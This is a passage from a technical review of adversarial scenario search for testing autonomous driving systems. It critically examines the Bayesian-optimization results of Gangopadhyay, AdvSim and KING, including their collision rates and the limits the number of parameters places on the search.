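| 47.2 | 14.9 | 6.2 | 3 | 33 |
| 60 | 20 | 0 | 4 | 45 |
| 60 | 18.6 | 10 | 3 | 49 |
| 42.4 | 11.6 | 7.2 | 4 | 15 |

If the vehicle brakes only after its radar detects the pedestrian, it could not have stopped in time in any of these cases. An engineer could have predicted these failures from the stopping distance, without a search. All five pedestrians are also running. At 17.8 km/h, a person covers 100 metres in about 20 seconds.

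Gangopadhyay and colleagues saw no violations at decelerations above 5 metres per second squared, and concluded that braking harder than that would be a safe strategy for this scenario. That conclusion seems too strong, because even at 6 metres per second squared, a vehicle travelling faster than about 48 km/h cannot stop within 15 metres. At those speeds, avoiding the pedestrian depends on when the two paths cross, and the search may have missed a timing that leads to a collision.

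### Removing the regions already found

A search for the lowest score returns one failure. To find several, Gangopadhyay and colleagues removed the area around each failure from the search space and restarted the search in what was left.

One example of the method uses a sine wave that repeats every 1,600 units on a range from 0 to 5,000, where negative values count as failures. The first search finds a low point at 1,200. A second search looks for the places on either side where the curve crosses zero. It squares the scores so that zero becomes the lowest possible value, which the same optimizer can find. The crossings are at 800 and 1,600. The method discards everything between them and searches 0 to 800 and 1,600 to 5,000 separately. It repeats these steps until it has no regions left to search.

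With more parameters, the crossings along each axis define a box, and removing it leaves up to two new regions per parameter. In the pedestrian test, each failure would need eight boundary searches and leave up to eight regions to explore. Each search is a separate Bayesian optimization that needs its own simulated runs. The authors showed that the method could find all 512 low regions of a ten-parameter formula, but a formula takes almost no time to evaluate, and they don't report the total number of runs for the driving test.

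Boxes also fit some failures poorly. In all five listed cases, the vehicle was going between 3.0 and 3.6 times as fast as the pedestrian, which suggests a single pattern in which the two reach the same place at the same time. Such failures would form a diagonal band through the parameter space, and dividing that band into boxes can make one kind of failure look like many.

### From starting conditions to behaviour

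The pedestrian in that test keeps the same speed and direction whatever the vehicle does. Abeysirigoonawardena, Shkurti and Dudek (2019) instead searched over how the other road users behave. Their project page, *Generating Adversarial Self-Driving Scenarios in High-Fidelity Simulators*, presents such scenarios as a preliminary check on driving software that complements measuring road miles per human intervention.

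In the set-up that Zhong and colleagues describe in their survey, the ego vehicle meets another car and a pedestrian at an unprotected right turn in CARLA, an open-source simulator. The driving system is a lane follower that takes input from a front camera and was trained to imitate example driving. It can also keep its distance and brake in an emergency. The car and the pedestrian each follow a *policy*, a rule that sets the actor's next position and speed based on the current situation. A Gaussian process uses the policies to predict how close the actors will come to the ego vehicle, and expected improvement is used to choose which policies to try next. The goal was to reach a first dangerous scenario in as few simulations as possible. Zhong and colleagues don't report the number of simulations or collisions, so we can't tell from their survey how well the search worked.

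A policy lets another road user react to the ego vehicle. For example, a pedestrian might step out when the ego vehicle comes within a certain distance, then walk at a certain speed. This policy has two parameters, the same number as a fixed speed and angle. If the ego vehicle slows down early, the pedestrian steps out later, and the close encounter still happens. With fixed starting conditions, the same early braking might let the pedestrian cross well ahead of the car. A failure found with a policy may therefore still occur when the ego vehicle's timing changes slightly.

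The number of dimensions depends on how many numbers the rule contains, not on how many time steps the scenario lasts. But a short rule allows only a few kinds of motion. A pedestrian who follows the rule above, for example, will never hesitate halfway across. Adding numbers to the rule can allow that, but it also gives the search more dimensions to cover. According to Zhong and colleagues, researchers had not agreed on how to balance the range of motion against the number of dimensions. Actors that respond to the ego vehicle can also become unrealistic, for example if a pedestrian waits at the kerb until the car is too close to stop, then steps out.

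### What the early studies left open

Each of the car studies covered one type of scene and, where the parameters are known, varied only three or four. The driving systems were also simple: a cruise control, a camera-based lane follower, and a vehicle model whose radar reached 15 metres ahead. None of these searches tested a full chain of lidar-based detection, forecasting and planning. Such a test was possible by 2020, when AV-Fuzzer applied an evolutionary search to Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's complete driving system. Zhong and colleagues complain more generally that many methods had been shown to work on only one or two systems, which were well short of commercial quality.

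Closest distance was the usual objective. It ignores harsh braking and broken traffic rules, and AdvSim later compared it with a broader score.

The studies also rarely compared search methods, so it is hard to tell how much the surrogate models helped. Gangopadhyay and colleagues did not compare their search with random sampling, which might have done well in their scenario. For the first failure in the table, they found that the pedestrian came within the safety margin at speeds from about 15.7 to 19.8 km/h, which is 28% of the permitted range. With the other three parameters held at their values from that failure, random draws of the speed would find a failure in about four runs on average.

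## How does AdvSim find failures of a full lidar-based driving system?

Wang and colleagues at Uber's self-driving unit and the University of Toronto built AdvSim to test the full chain of detection, forecasting and planning, which the early searches had left out. AdvSim starts from a recorded street scene, changes how one nearby vehicle moves, rewrites the lidar data to match, and runs the whole driving system on the result. Using Bayesian optimization to choose the changes, AdvSim produced more than 4,000 scenarios.

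### Scenes and driving systems

The recordings come from UrbanScenarios, a dataset of 5,000 drives of 25 seconds each in several North American cities. In many of them the ego vehicle barely interacts with other road users, so changing another vehicle's path would have no effect. To find the busy moments, Wang and colleagues took a starting point every two seconds and generated 100 possible ego paths for each manoeuvre, such as keeping the lane or changing it. They then counted how many of those paths would hit another road user, ignoring parked vehicles and the vehicle directly ahead. From each recording they kept the six seconds with the highest share of hits, which gave them 3,953 scenes for training and 409 for validation. The results below come from the validation scenes, so they describe unusually busy moments rather than ordinary driving.

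They tested four research systems:

- IL (imitation learning) predicts the ego vehicle's future positions directly from lidar and map data, without listing the objects around it.
- NMP predicts how costly it would be to drive through each location, and learns detection and forecasting alongside.
- PLT detects other road users, forecasts their motion, and picks a path by adding up several costs whose weights it has learned.
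- P3 predicts which areas will be occupied at each moment and uses that prediction as its safety cost.

Members of the same research group had designed NMP, PLT and P3, but AdvSim treats all four as black boxes.

### Choosing a vehicle and changing its motion

AdvSim normally changes the vehicle that comes closest to the ego vehicle during the scene, although it can also change several at once. It writes the change as

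$$\delta=\big(\Delta x_0,\Delta y_0,\Delta\theta_0,\Delta v_0,\;a_0,\dot\kappa_0,\;\dots,\;a_{T-1},\dot\kappa_{T-1}\big),$$

where $T$ is the number of time steps. The first four numbers shift the vehicle's starting position, heading and speed. Each step then has an acceleration $a_t$ and a rate $\dot\kappa_t$ at which the path's curvature changes. Because the numbers set the change in curvature and not the curvature itself, the vehicle turns its wheels gradually. The kinematic bicycle model converts the list into positions.

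| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Starting position, on each axis | 5 metres either way |
| Starting speed | 5 metres per second either way |
| Starting heading | 45 degrees either way |
| Acceleration | −2 to 2 metres per second squared |
| Sideways acceleration | −3 to 3 metres per second squared |
| Curvature | −0.2 to 0.2 per metre |
| Change of curvature | 0.05 per metre per unit of time |

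AdvSim's limits allow only fairly mild driving. Sideways acceleration equals speed squared times curvature, so the limit on it prevents a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second from turning with a radius below 33 metres. At the maximum braking of 2 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 7.5 seconds to stop, so AdvSim cannot make a fast car ahead slam on its brakes.

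The starting state allows much bigger changes. A five-metre sideways shift is more than a lane's width, so the car in the cut-in example could start in the ego vehicle's lane. A car that starts 5 metres per second slower is 25 metres further back after five seconds, the same distance it would lose by braking at the limit the whole time.

Before the search begins, AdvSim samples about 200,000 random trajectories for the chosen vehicle. It discards those that leave the road, hit another road user, or hit the ego vehicle as the human driver originally drove it. If fewer than 100 trajectories remain, AdvSim tries the next closest vehicle.

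The survivors form a feasible set $\mathcal{T}$. When the search proposes a perturbation $\delta$, AdvSim computes its path and then replaces it with the most similar trajectory in the set,

$$\tau(\delta)=\arg\min_{\tau\in\mathcal{T}}\big\|\tau-\mathrm{bicycle}(s_0,\delta)\big\|_2,$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. This step is called a *projection*. If a proposed cut-in would clip a parked van, for instance, the driving system faces the nearest sampled cut-in that misses the van.

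### The recorded human path stays free

Because of the rule about the human driver, every AdvSim scenario has at least one known path without a collision, so a tester can rule out the objection that the crash was unavoidable. Wang and colleagues also use this path as the correct answer when they retrain a driving system on the altered scenes.

But that path is known to be safe only in hindsight. The human drove it without seeing the altered vehicle, and might have braked or moved over if a car had been swerving nearby.

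The rule also removes many useful tests. If the human driver in the recording held a steady 15 metres per second, AdvSim discards any cut-in that would force the ego vehicle to slow down, because a car following the recorded path would collide with the altered vehicle. The Waymo cut-in described earlier, with a 5-metre gap and a closing speed of 4.4 metres per second, would be allowed only if the recorded driver had happened to slow down at the same moment. A driving system that exactly repeated the recorded drive would never collide in an AdvSim scenario, so all the collisions come from plans that depart from the human's path, sometimes in reaction to the altered vehicle.

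### Rewriting the lidar data

After moving the vehicle, AdvSim has to update the lidar points at both the old and new positions. It uses a three-dimensional model of the street to fill in the background that the vehicle used to hide. AdvSim arranges the real and simulated points as images in which each pixel holds the distance along one laser ray. For each ray, it keeps the shorter distance, because a lidar measures the nearest surface. The rest of the data stays as recorded.

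Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues (2020) described the simulator in *LiDARsim*. They built each street model from about three drives through the same place, after removing anything that moved. They also collected more than 25,000 objects, mainly vehicles, from real lidar data. A passing sensor rarely sees both sides of a vehicle, so they mirrored the points to complete the shape.

Ray casting alone returns a distance whenever a simulated ray meets a surface. Real lidar gives about 10% fewer points, partly because some surfaces reflect too little light back to the sensor. A neural network trained on real data predicts which rays would not return, and the simulator drops them.

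To check the result, Manivasagam and colleagues took a vehicle detector trained only on real data and ran it on real scenes and on simulated copies of them. They counted a vehicle as detected if the predicted and true outlines overlapped enough, measured as their shared area divided by the total area they cover. With a threshold of 0.5, 94.7% of vehicles had the same outcome, detected or missed, in both versions. At 0.7 the figure was 86.5%, so the outcomes differed for about one vehicle in seven.

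These are good figures for a simulator, but they come from copies of real scenes. No real lidar data exist for a vehicle that AdvSim has moved, so nobody can run the same check on the altered scenes. If a missed detection causes a collision in one of them, a tester can't be sure that real sensor data would have led to the same miss.

### The plan and its score

The driving system plans only once, from one second of lidar data, so only the altered vehicle's motion in that second can affect the plan. Its later motion determines whether the plan ends in a collision. A tester could therefore run the driving system once for a given first second and check many continuations using only geometry, which takes very little computation. AdvSim instead uses a full query for every candidate.

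AdvSim's search can also be used in closed-loop testing, where the driving agent reacts as the scene unfolds. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt AdvSim with Bayesian optimization to test agents this way in the CARLA simulator. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning on inputs ranging from a few numbers describing the situation to images, so this version did not test the lidar-based systems.

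The full objective has three parts,

$$J(\delta)=\ell_{\mathrm{IL}}+\sum_t \ell^{\,t}_{\mathrm{col}}+\sum_t c^{\,t}_{s}.$$

The imitation term $\ell_{\mathrm{IL}}$ grows as the plan moves away from the path the human drove. The collision term $\ell^{\,t}_{\mathrm{col}}$ penalises collisions with any other road user at each time step. The last term, $c^{\,t}_{s}$, covers leaving the lane, hard acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. Wang and colleagues' formula takes the minimum of the sum over possible plans, but their algorithm scores the single plan the driving system outputs.

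AdvSim compares different combinations of these terms on P3. It also tests two objectives from earlier work: the closest distance to the ego vehicle, and the cost function that P3's designers used to train it.

| Objective | Collisions within 5 s (%) | Distance from human path at 5 s (m) | Sideways acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original scenes) | 8.5 | 4.74 | 3.09 | 1.79 |
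| All three terms | 29.5 | 6.12 | 3.33 | 2.17 |
| Imitation only | 14.8 | 7.06 | 3.22 | 2.31 |
| Collision only | 30.6 | 5.31 | 3.01 | 1.86 |
| Imitation and collision | 32.0 | 6.63 | 3.18 | 2.18 |
| Lane and comfort only | 9.0 | 5.30 | 3.52 | 2.08 |
| Collision, lane and comfort | 30.6 | 5.61 | 3.44 | 2.07 |
| Closest distance | 13.5 | 5.57 | 3.16 | 2.00 |
| P3's training cost | 18.3 | 5.76 | 3.02 | 1.96 |

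Wang and colleagues used only the imitation and collision terms in their other experiments, so the main results do not use the full three-part objective. Most of the gain comes from the collision term. Every objective that includes it reaches between 29.5% and 32.0%, a difference of about ten scenes out of 409. Adding the imitation term to the collision term raises the result by 1.4 percentage points, or about six scenes.

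The weak result for closest distance is more surprising, since a graded distance should guide the search better than a record of crashes alone. Wang and colleagues don't explain it. One possible reason is that vehicles in neighbouring lanes often pass safely within a metre or two of each other, so a search that rewards closeness can score well by placing the altered vehicle alongside the ego vehicle.

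### Collision rates before and after the search

Collision rates rose for all four systems, though by very different amounts. The last column is calculated from the published three-second and five-second rates.

| System | Original scenes, within 5 s (%) | Altered scenes, within 3 s (%) | Altered scenes, within 5 s (%) | Share of altered-scene collisions after 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL | 20.4 | 8.9 | 25.2 | 65% |
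| NMP | 14.5 | 14.2 | 42.2 | 66% |
| PLT | 12.1 | 5.5 | 31.6 | 83% |
| P3 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 32.0 | 88% |

The average rate rose from 13.9% to 32.8%, an increase of about 136%. Wang and colleagues describe it as over 200% more, which would be correct only for the new rate as a percentage of the old one.

The rates on the original scenes are high given that the human driver did not crash in these recordings. The scenes leave little room to maneuver, and the other road users do not react to the plan. Most collisions also happen late in the plan, when a closed-loop system would already have replanned several times.

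Detection and forecasting also got worse. NMP's average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, fell from 81.7 to 72.7, and its average forecasting error at five seconds grew from 2.80 to 3.21 metres. PLT's precision fell from 83.5 to 75.2. The simulated lidar is probably not the main cause, because in tests by Manivasagam and colleagues a detector scored slightly higher on simulated than real data at the same overlap threshold (77.9 against 75.2). But the AdvSim results do not show how many collisions began with a detection error. To find out, the tester would have to rerun the failures while giving the planner the true positions.

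Wang and colleagues show one collision for each system. IL avoids a fast vehicle changing lanes behind it and hits the vehicle in front. NMP hits a merging vehicle. PLT hits a vehicle and two hidden pedestrians at a crossroads, and P3 hits a pedestrian crossing the road. In three of the four cases, the ego vehicle hits a road user whose motion AdvSim had not changed. Wang and colleagues also show scenes in which the search found no collision, including one where P3 changes lanes smoothly around a bus whose motion AdvSim had changed.

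AdvSim then ran each system on the scenes made for the others. Scenes usually worked best against the system they were made for. P3 collided in 32.0% of the scenes made for it but in only 6.8% of those made for IL, which is lower than its collision rate on the original recordings.

IL was the exception, colliding in 26.4% of the scenes made for P3 but only 25.2% of those made for IL itself, so the search against IL missed some worse cases. The imitation term may be responsible, because it gives a high score to plans that stray far from the human path even if they hit nothing. IL's plans ended 10.77 metres from the human path in its own scenes and 8.37 metres from it in P3's.

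### Retraining on the failures

Wang and colleagues also used AdvSim scenes from the training set to improve P3. They trained it for 80,000 steps on ordinary data and then for 10,000 more on altered scenes, with the recorded human path as the target. The collision rate fell from 32.0% to 17.7% on altered validation scenes and from 8.5% to 7.3% on original scenes.

In one altered scene, a bus ahead reverses. The original P3 changes lanes to avoid the bus, and a vehicle approaching in that lane hits P3 from behind. After retraining, P3 passes the bus and quickly returns to its lane.

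Most of the improvement did not depend on AdvSim. For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained P3 for the same 10,000 extra steps on difficult recorded scenes without changing anyone's motion. This lowered the rate to 21.1% on altered scenes and 7.0% on original ones. The AdvSim scenes therefore account for 3.4 points of the 14.3-point drop.

The 17.7% also appears to come from scenes the search had tailored to the original P3. Since such scenes are much less effective against other systems, some of the fall may reflect that the retrained P3 is a different system. A new search against the retrained version would have settled this, but Wang and colleagues don't report one. They do show that retraining lowered P3's rates on scenes made for the other three systems, from 6.8–14.0% to 5.3–11.6%.

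### Bayesian optimization against other search methods

Wang and colleagues compared Bayesian optimization with four other methods on P3. For Bayesian optimization, they used the settings given earlier (75 queries, 20 of them initial, and an upper confidence bound with $\kappa = 3$). The last column below is the reported computing time divided by the number of queries.

| Method | Collisions within 5 s (%) | Queries per scene | GPU-hours per scene | Seconds per query |
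|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimization | 28.5 | 75 | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| Genetic algorithm | 23.3 | 1,600 | 1.33 | 3.0 |
| NES | 19.1 | 400 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| Random search | 14.7 | 100 | 0.08 | 2.9 |
| Bandit-TD | 14.6 | 100 | 0.08 | 2.9 |

The genetic algorithm kept a population of 32 candidates over 50 generations. NES estimates a slope by scoring random variations of the current candidate, and Bandit-TD also reuses information from its earlier estimates.

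All five methods took about three seconds per query, so fitting the Gaussian process added no noticeable time. Bayesian optimization would need about 25 GPU-hours for all 409 scenes, and the genetic algorithm would need about 540.

Every other method had more queries than Bayesian optimization. The genetic algorithm had 21 times as many and still caused fewer collisions. This is good evidence that Bayesian optimization was more efficient than these versions of the other methods. Wang and colleagues report only the final rates, so the methods can't be compared after the same number of queries.

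The name "random search" is misleading here because the method changes one number at a time rather than drawing independent trajectories. Each step is 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the method steps the other way if the score does not rise. With 24 numbers, 100 such steps would change each number about four times. The comparison omits the simplest alternative, which is to draw 75 trajectories at random from the feasible set and keep the worst, so it can't show how much the Gaussian process contributed.

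Wang and colleagues also don't report repeated runs or error bars. If the 409 scenes are a random sample of such scenes, each collision rate has a standard error of about two percentage points. The lead over random search is nearly 14 points, much larger than that error. The lead over the genetic algorithm is less certain, at 5.2 points, or about 21 scenes. The standard error doesn't account for how much each search's result could change if it were rerun from different starting points.

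The collision rate for Bayesian optimization is also inconsistent. It is 28.5% in this comparison and 32.0% in the other experiments on P3, yet the distance from the human path, the sideways acceleration and the jerk are identical to two decimal places. The conference version by Wang and colleagues has the same mismatch. The two entries probably describe the same run, with a wrong collision rate in one of them. If 32.0% is correct, Bayesian optimization beat the other methods by more than this comparison shows. If 28.5% is correct, the main results overstate P3's collision rate by about 14 scenes, which is more than the difference between most of the objectives that include the collision term.

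### Searching a finite list

Wang and colleagues attribute the success of Bayesian optimization partly to a low-dimensional search space. The perturbation has $4+2T$ numbers, where $T$ is the number of time steps, but they don't give the length of a step. With half-second steps over five seconds, there would be 24 numbers. The Bayesian optimization method they cite comes from *BayesOpt Adversarial Attack* (Ru, Cobb and colleagues, 2020), which used it to fool image classifiers. Ru, Cobb and colleagues, like Frazier, put the usual limit at about 20 dimensions. To stay within 20 over five seconds, AdvSim could have at most eight time steps, each lasting over 0.6 seconds.

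The projection makes this count less informative than it seems. It maps every proposal from the search to one of a finite set of feasible trajectories, and the driving system is tested only on those. In a scene where only 100 trajectories are feasible, 75 queries could cover up to three quarters of the possible tests. Running all 100 would take about five minutes, the same as the budget for random search, and would be certain to find the worst one. A good result in such a scene would not be evidence that a Gaussian process can search 24 dimensions.

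The model's guidance matters much more in scenes with long lists. If 20,000 trajectories survive, 75 random draws have a less than 0.4% chance of including the worst one. Wang and colleagues report only the minimum list length, 100, so it is unclear which kind of scene was typical. Their results appear to support Bayesian optimization over sampled lists of trajectories, but are much weaker evidence for using it to control acceleration and steering freely at every step.

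The list may also lack some important motions. Suppose AdvSim draws each acceleration independently and evenly between −2 and 2 metres per second squared, with ten steps. Acceleration in some steps then tends to cancel out hard braking in others. The chance that a trajectory's braking averages more than 1.5 metres per second squared is about 1 in 390,000, so a sample of 200,000 would probably contain none. If the search produced sustained braking, the projection would replace it with something milder. Wang and colleagues do not say how they drew the samples, and a different method could avoid the problem.

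The projection also gives the objective flat areas with steps between them, even if the driving system responds gradually. All perturbations that lead to the same listed trajectory get the same score, and the score can jump when a tiny change leads to a different one. This fits Wang and colleagues' remark that the score is not smooth.

Such jumps violate the smoothness that a Gaussian process assumes. Ru and colleagues had a similar problem because an image classifier either makes the intended mistake or does not. They replaced that yes-or-no result with a gradually changing score based on the classifier's probabilities. AdvSim's collision term may also change gradually, but the projection reintroduces the jumps.

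The model can still be useful if it captures a broad trend, such as slower starting speeds leading to more collisions, and treats the small jumps as noise. Wang and colleagues do not publish the best score after each query, which would show whether this happened. Some of the collisions credited to Bayesian optimization may therefore have come from the first 20 queries, which were chosen without the model.

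## How does the number of parameters limit the search?

The search over the two-number cut-in has two dimensions. AdvSim's search over one vehicle's motion has 24 dimensions if each time step lasts half a second, and changing five vehicles at once raises that to 120. With steps of a tenth of a second, the totals would be 104 and 520.

Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues used even more parameters in *KING* (2022). Their scenarios last 20 seconds, and each actor has an acceleration and a steering value at each of 80 steps, which makes 160 parameters for one actor, 320 for two and 640 for four.

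No practical number of tests can cover spaces of this size. If the tester tries only a low and a high setting of each parameter, the two-parameter cut-in has four combinations, but a scenario with 24 parameters has nearly 17 million, and AdvSim's budget is 75 queries. Bayesian optimization can use far fewer tests than there are combinations because each test also informs the predictions for similar scenarios. But as the number of parameters grows, a smaller share of scenarios is similar enough to a tested one for its result to help.

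### Distance between tests

Rescale every parameter to run from 0 to 1 and draw two scenarios at random. Their squared difference in any one parameter averages 1/6, and squared differences add up, so the mean squared distance between them is $D/6$ with $D$ parameters. If every parameter has the length scale $\ell$, the squared-exponential kernel gives two scores at that distance a correlation of

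$$\exp\left(-\frac{D}{12\,\ell^2}\right).$$

| Parameters | Typical distance | Correlation at that distance, $\ell=0.5$ | Length scale that keeps it at 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 2.00 | 0.0003 | 1.22 |
| 120 | 4.47 | $4\times10^{-18}$ | 2.74 |

One test gives some information about most of the space when there are four parameters, but almost none about a typical scenario elsewhere when there are 24. Even with 75 tests spread at random over the 24-parameter space, the nearest one to a new candidate typically has a correlation of only about 0.02 with it, and all 75 together reduce the standard deviation of the prediction there by less than 0.1%.

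Running more tests does not fix this, at least not with any realistic number of them. Hvarfner and colleagues calculated how much information evenly spread tests give a Gaussian process with a length scale of 0.5. With 18 parameters, the information gained did not visibly differ from that of a model in which all scores are unrelated until about 3,000 tests, and with 24 parameters, 5,000 tests were not enough.

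### Where the search goes when tests are unrelated

A model like this still picks a next test, but it has very little to base the choice on. Hvarfner and colleagues proved a limit on how far expected improvement then moves from the best test so far. If the tests so far are uncorrelated and a candidate correlates with at most one of them, the correlation $\rho$ between the next query and the best test so far satisfies

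$$\rho\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}}\;\ge\;\frac{J^{*}_n-c}{\sigma_f},$$

where $c$ is the model's mean and $J^{*}_n$ is the best score, which must lie above $c$. If the best score is one standard deviation above the mean, $\rho$ must be at least 0.54. With a length scale of 0.5, the next query then lies within 0.55 of the best one, in a space where two random scenarios are typically 2 apart.

AdvSim uses the upper confidence bound instead, with $\kappa=3$. Under the same conditions, with $c=0$ and $\sigma_f=1$, a candidate's rating is $\rho J^{*}_n+\kappa\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. This is highest at $\rho=J^{*}_n/\sqrt{(J^{*}_n)^2+\kappa^2}$, which is 0.32 when the best score is 1. The rating there is 3.16, compared with 3.00 for every candidate far from all the tests. The highest rating is therefore again in the neighbourhood of the best test, but it is only slightly higher than the rating far away,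 and the acquisition function is flat nearly everywhere else.

That flatness is a practical problem because the usual optimizer has to follow a slope. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) measured how far the optimizer moved from its random starting points. With short length scales and many parameters, it did not move at all, even with LogEI. The tester then runs one of the random starting points, so Bayesian optimization becomes random search with extra computation. If the optimizer also starts from slightly altered copies of the best tests, it finds the slopes near them and the search becomes local.

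### Longer length scales and what they assume

If the length scale grows with the square root of $D$, it exactly offsets the growth in distances, so the typical correlation stays at 0.26 however many parameters there are (last column of the table). Hvarfner and colleagues build this scaling into their prior on the length scales. The most probable length scale under that prior is 0.5 for six parameters and 1.0 for 24.

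A longer length scale is a stronger assumption about the objective. With 24 parameters and a length scale of 1.22, the tester expects scores to stay fairly similar when one parameter moves across its entire range, with a correlation of 0.72. AdvSim's sideways starting position has a range of 10 metres, so moving a car over by one 3.5-metre lane leaves a correlation of 0.96. Before seeing any data, the tester therefore assumes that a car starting in the ego vehicle's lane and one starting in the next lane will score almost the same, which is doubtful for a test about collisions.

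The assumption suits some parameters much better than others. Changing the acceleration in the first half-second from −2 to 2 metres per second squared moves the car 9.5 metres further along after five seconds. The same change in the last half-second moves it only 0.5 metres further, so a long length scale is reasonable for the last step but less so for the first.

Refitting the length scales during the search can in principle correct this, but 75 scores are very few for fitting 24 length scales. Papenmeier and colleagues tried to recover a known length scale of 1 from simulated data with 50 parameters. When they maximised the likelihood alone, the estimates varied widely between repetitions. When they added a prior that favoured a length scale of about a third, the estimates stayed at that wrong value with both 100 and 1,000 tests. At AdvSim's budget, the choice of prior will probably affect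 the search more than anything the tester learns about length scales during it.

### The regret bound at 75 queries

Srinivas and colleagues' guarantee for the upper confidence bound gives another view of the same limit. Let $R_N$ be the *regret*, the sum of the gaps between the best possible score and the score of each query. With a prior variance of 1, their bound on the average gap is

$$\frac{R_N}{N}\le\sqrt{\frac{C_1\,\beta_N\,\gamma_N}{N}},\qquad C_1=\frac{8}{\log(1+\sigma_\varepsilon^{-2})}.$$

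Here $\beta_N$ is the square of the multiplier $\kappa$ that the theorem prescribes at query $N$, and $\gamma_N$ is the *maximal information gain*, the most that any $N$ tests could reveal about the objective:

$$\gamma_N=\max_{\delta^{(1)},\dots,\delta^{(N)}}\frac{1}{2}\log\left|\mathbf{I}+\sigma_\varepsilon^{-2}\mathbf{K}_N\right|.$$

The average gap shrinks only if $\gamma_N$ grows more slowly than $N$, meaning that later tests add less and less information. For the squared-exponential kernel, $\gamma_N$ eventually grows no faster than $(\log N)^{D+1}$. Ignoring constant factors, this bound falls below $N$ for good after about 93 queries with two parameters and after about $10^{52}$ queries with 24.

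The bound at 75 queries can also be calculated directly. With 24 parameters and a length scale of 0.5, the tester can easily find 75 scenarios with nearly unrelated scores, so $\mathbf{K}_N$ is close to the identity matrix and $\gamma_N$ is close to $\frac{N}{2}\log(1+\sigma_\varepsilon^{-2})$. When this is substituted into the bound, the noise and $N$ cancel, leaving $2\sqrt{\beta_N}$. For a list of 1,000 candidates and 90% confidence, that is about 12 standard deviations of the score. But 1,000 unrelated scores typically span only about 6.5 standard deviations from lowest to highest, so even a tester who chose the worst candidate every time would satisfy the bound.

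The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee here, though the search may still succeed. The theorem also does not strictly apply to AdvSim, because it requires a larger $\kappa$ that rises during the search, while AdvSim keeps $\kappa$ at 3.

### More actors in AdvSim

Wang and colleagues tested AdvSim on the driving system P3, changing the trajectories of one to five vehicles in each scene. The middle column below gives the number of dimensions under the half-second assumption. The last column shows how accurately P3 forecast which areas would be occupied after five seconds, with higher scores being better.

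| Vehicles changed | Collisions within 5 s (%) | Distance from human path at 5 s (m) | Dimensions | Sideways acceleration (m/s²) | Forecast score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0 | 6.63 | 24 | 3.18 | 45.9 |
| 2 | 33.5 | 7.21 | 48 | 3.28 | 42.1 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 7.10 | 72 | 3.38 | 39.2 |
| 4 | 28.4 | 7.36 | 96 | 3.73 | 33.5 |
| 5 | 26.9 | 7.86 | 120 | 4.62 | 30.5 |

The collision rate falls once the tester controls more than two vehicles, dropping by 6.6 percentage points, or about 27 of the 409 scenes, from two vehicles to five. This is unexpected, because a tester who controls five vehicles should be able to cause at least as many collisions as one who controls a single vehicle, since the other four could keep roughly to their recorded paths. The rise from one vehicle to two is only about six scenes and could easily be chance.

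Wang and colleagues suggest that the finite sample of trajectories for each vehicle may be responsible, since changing several vehicles together makes it harder to find plausible candidates. The number of combinations supports this, as five vehicles with 100 feasible trajectories each, the minimum that AdvSim allows, have 10 billion combinations. The only budget they give for Bayesian optimization is 75 queries, fewer than one per dimension with five vehicles.

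The imitation term in the score may also have contributed. The distance from the human path grew from 6.63 to 7.86 metres, so the searches with five vehicles may have scored well on their own objective while causing fewer crashes. Wang and colleagues do not report the objective values, which would show whether this happened. The forecast score fell, so the scenes did become harder in some respects, though part of the fall may come from having more unusually behaving vehicles to forecast.

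### Black-box searches in KING

The *KING* experiments compare search methods, including Bayesian optimization, more directly at high dimension. Hanselmann and colleagues used 80 routes from four towns in the CARLA simulator, each with one, two and four actors. The driving system, AIM-BEV, receives the true road layout and vehicle positions as an overhead image, so it has no detection stage that could fail. In these closed-loop tests, a search succeeds if the ego vehicle collides with an actor before any actor leaves the road or hits another actor.

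KING is a gradient method. After each run, it calculates how every acceleration and steering value affected the distance between the actor and the ego vehicle. It gets these gradients from the bicycle model that moves the actors, treating the ego vehicle's responses as fixed. The tester wrote the bicycle model and has its derivatives, so KING needs none from the driving system. The approximation is wrong whenever the ego vehicle would have reacted to the changed values, but the next run includes the actual reaction.

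The other methods get only a score from each run. CMA-ES is an evolutionary algorithm that adapts the spread and direction of its random changes. SimBA is the step-by-step method that Wang and colleagues called "random search". Every method had 180 seconds of computing time per route.

| Method | 1 actor, 160 numbers (%) | 2 actors, 320 numbers (%) | 4 actors, 640 numbers (%) | Overall (%) | Seconds to reach 50% |
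|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 62.50 | 68.75 | 68.75 | 66.67 | 9.66 |
| Bayesian optimization | 63.75 | 68.75 | 63.75 | 65.00 | 14.34 |
| SimBA | 60.00 | 71.25 | 61.25 | 64.17 | 15.84 |
| CMA-ES | 67.50 | 75.00 | 62.50 | 68.33 | 8.17 |
| Bandit-TD | 37.50 | 30.00 | 21.25 | 29.58 | not reached |
| KING, with gradients through the driving system | 81.25 | 76.25 | 80.00 | 79.17 | 14.09 |
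| KING | 86.25 | 82.50 | 78.75 | 82.50 | 7.78 |

Bayesian optimization found collisions in 156 of the 240 cases and random search in 160. The difference is far too small to say that either is better, but the Gaussian process gave no visible benefit. The AdvSim experiments did not include a comparison with plain random search.

KING leads because it gets more information from each run, not because it had a larger budget. At the reported time per run, 180 seconds allowed about 123 runs of Bayesian optimization and 101 of KING with one actor, and about 87 and 89 with four. With four actors, KING gets 640 derivatives from each run, while Bayesian optimization gets one score to fit a model of 640 parameters.

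The model also added computing time. With one actor, Bayesian optimization took 12% longer per run than random search, and with four actors it took 39% longer. In AdvSim, which used fewer parameters and a slower simulation, this overhead was too small to see.

Some features of the experiment may hide differences between methods. Many cases were easy. Random search reached a 50% collision rate after about seven runs' worth of computing, and Bayesian optimization reached it after about eight, when its model would have had almost no data. The collisions also did not have to be avoidable. With four actors, a rule-based driver with full information could not find a safe path in about a fifth of KING's scenarios.

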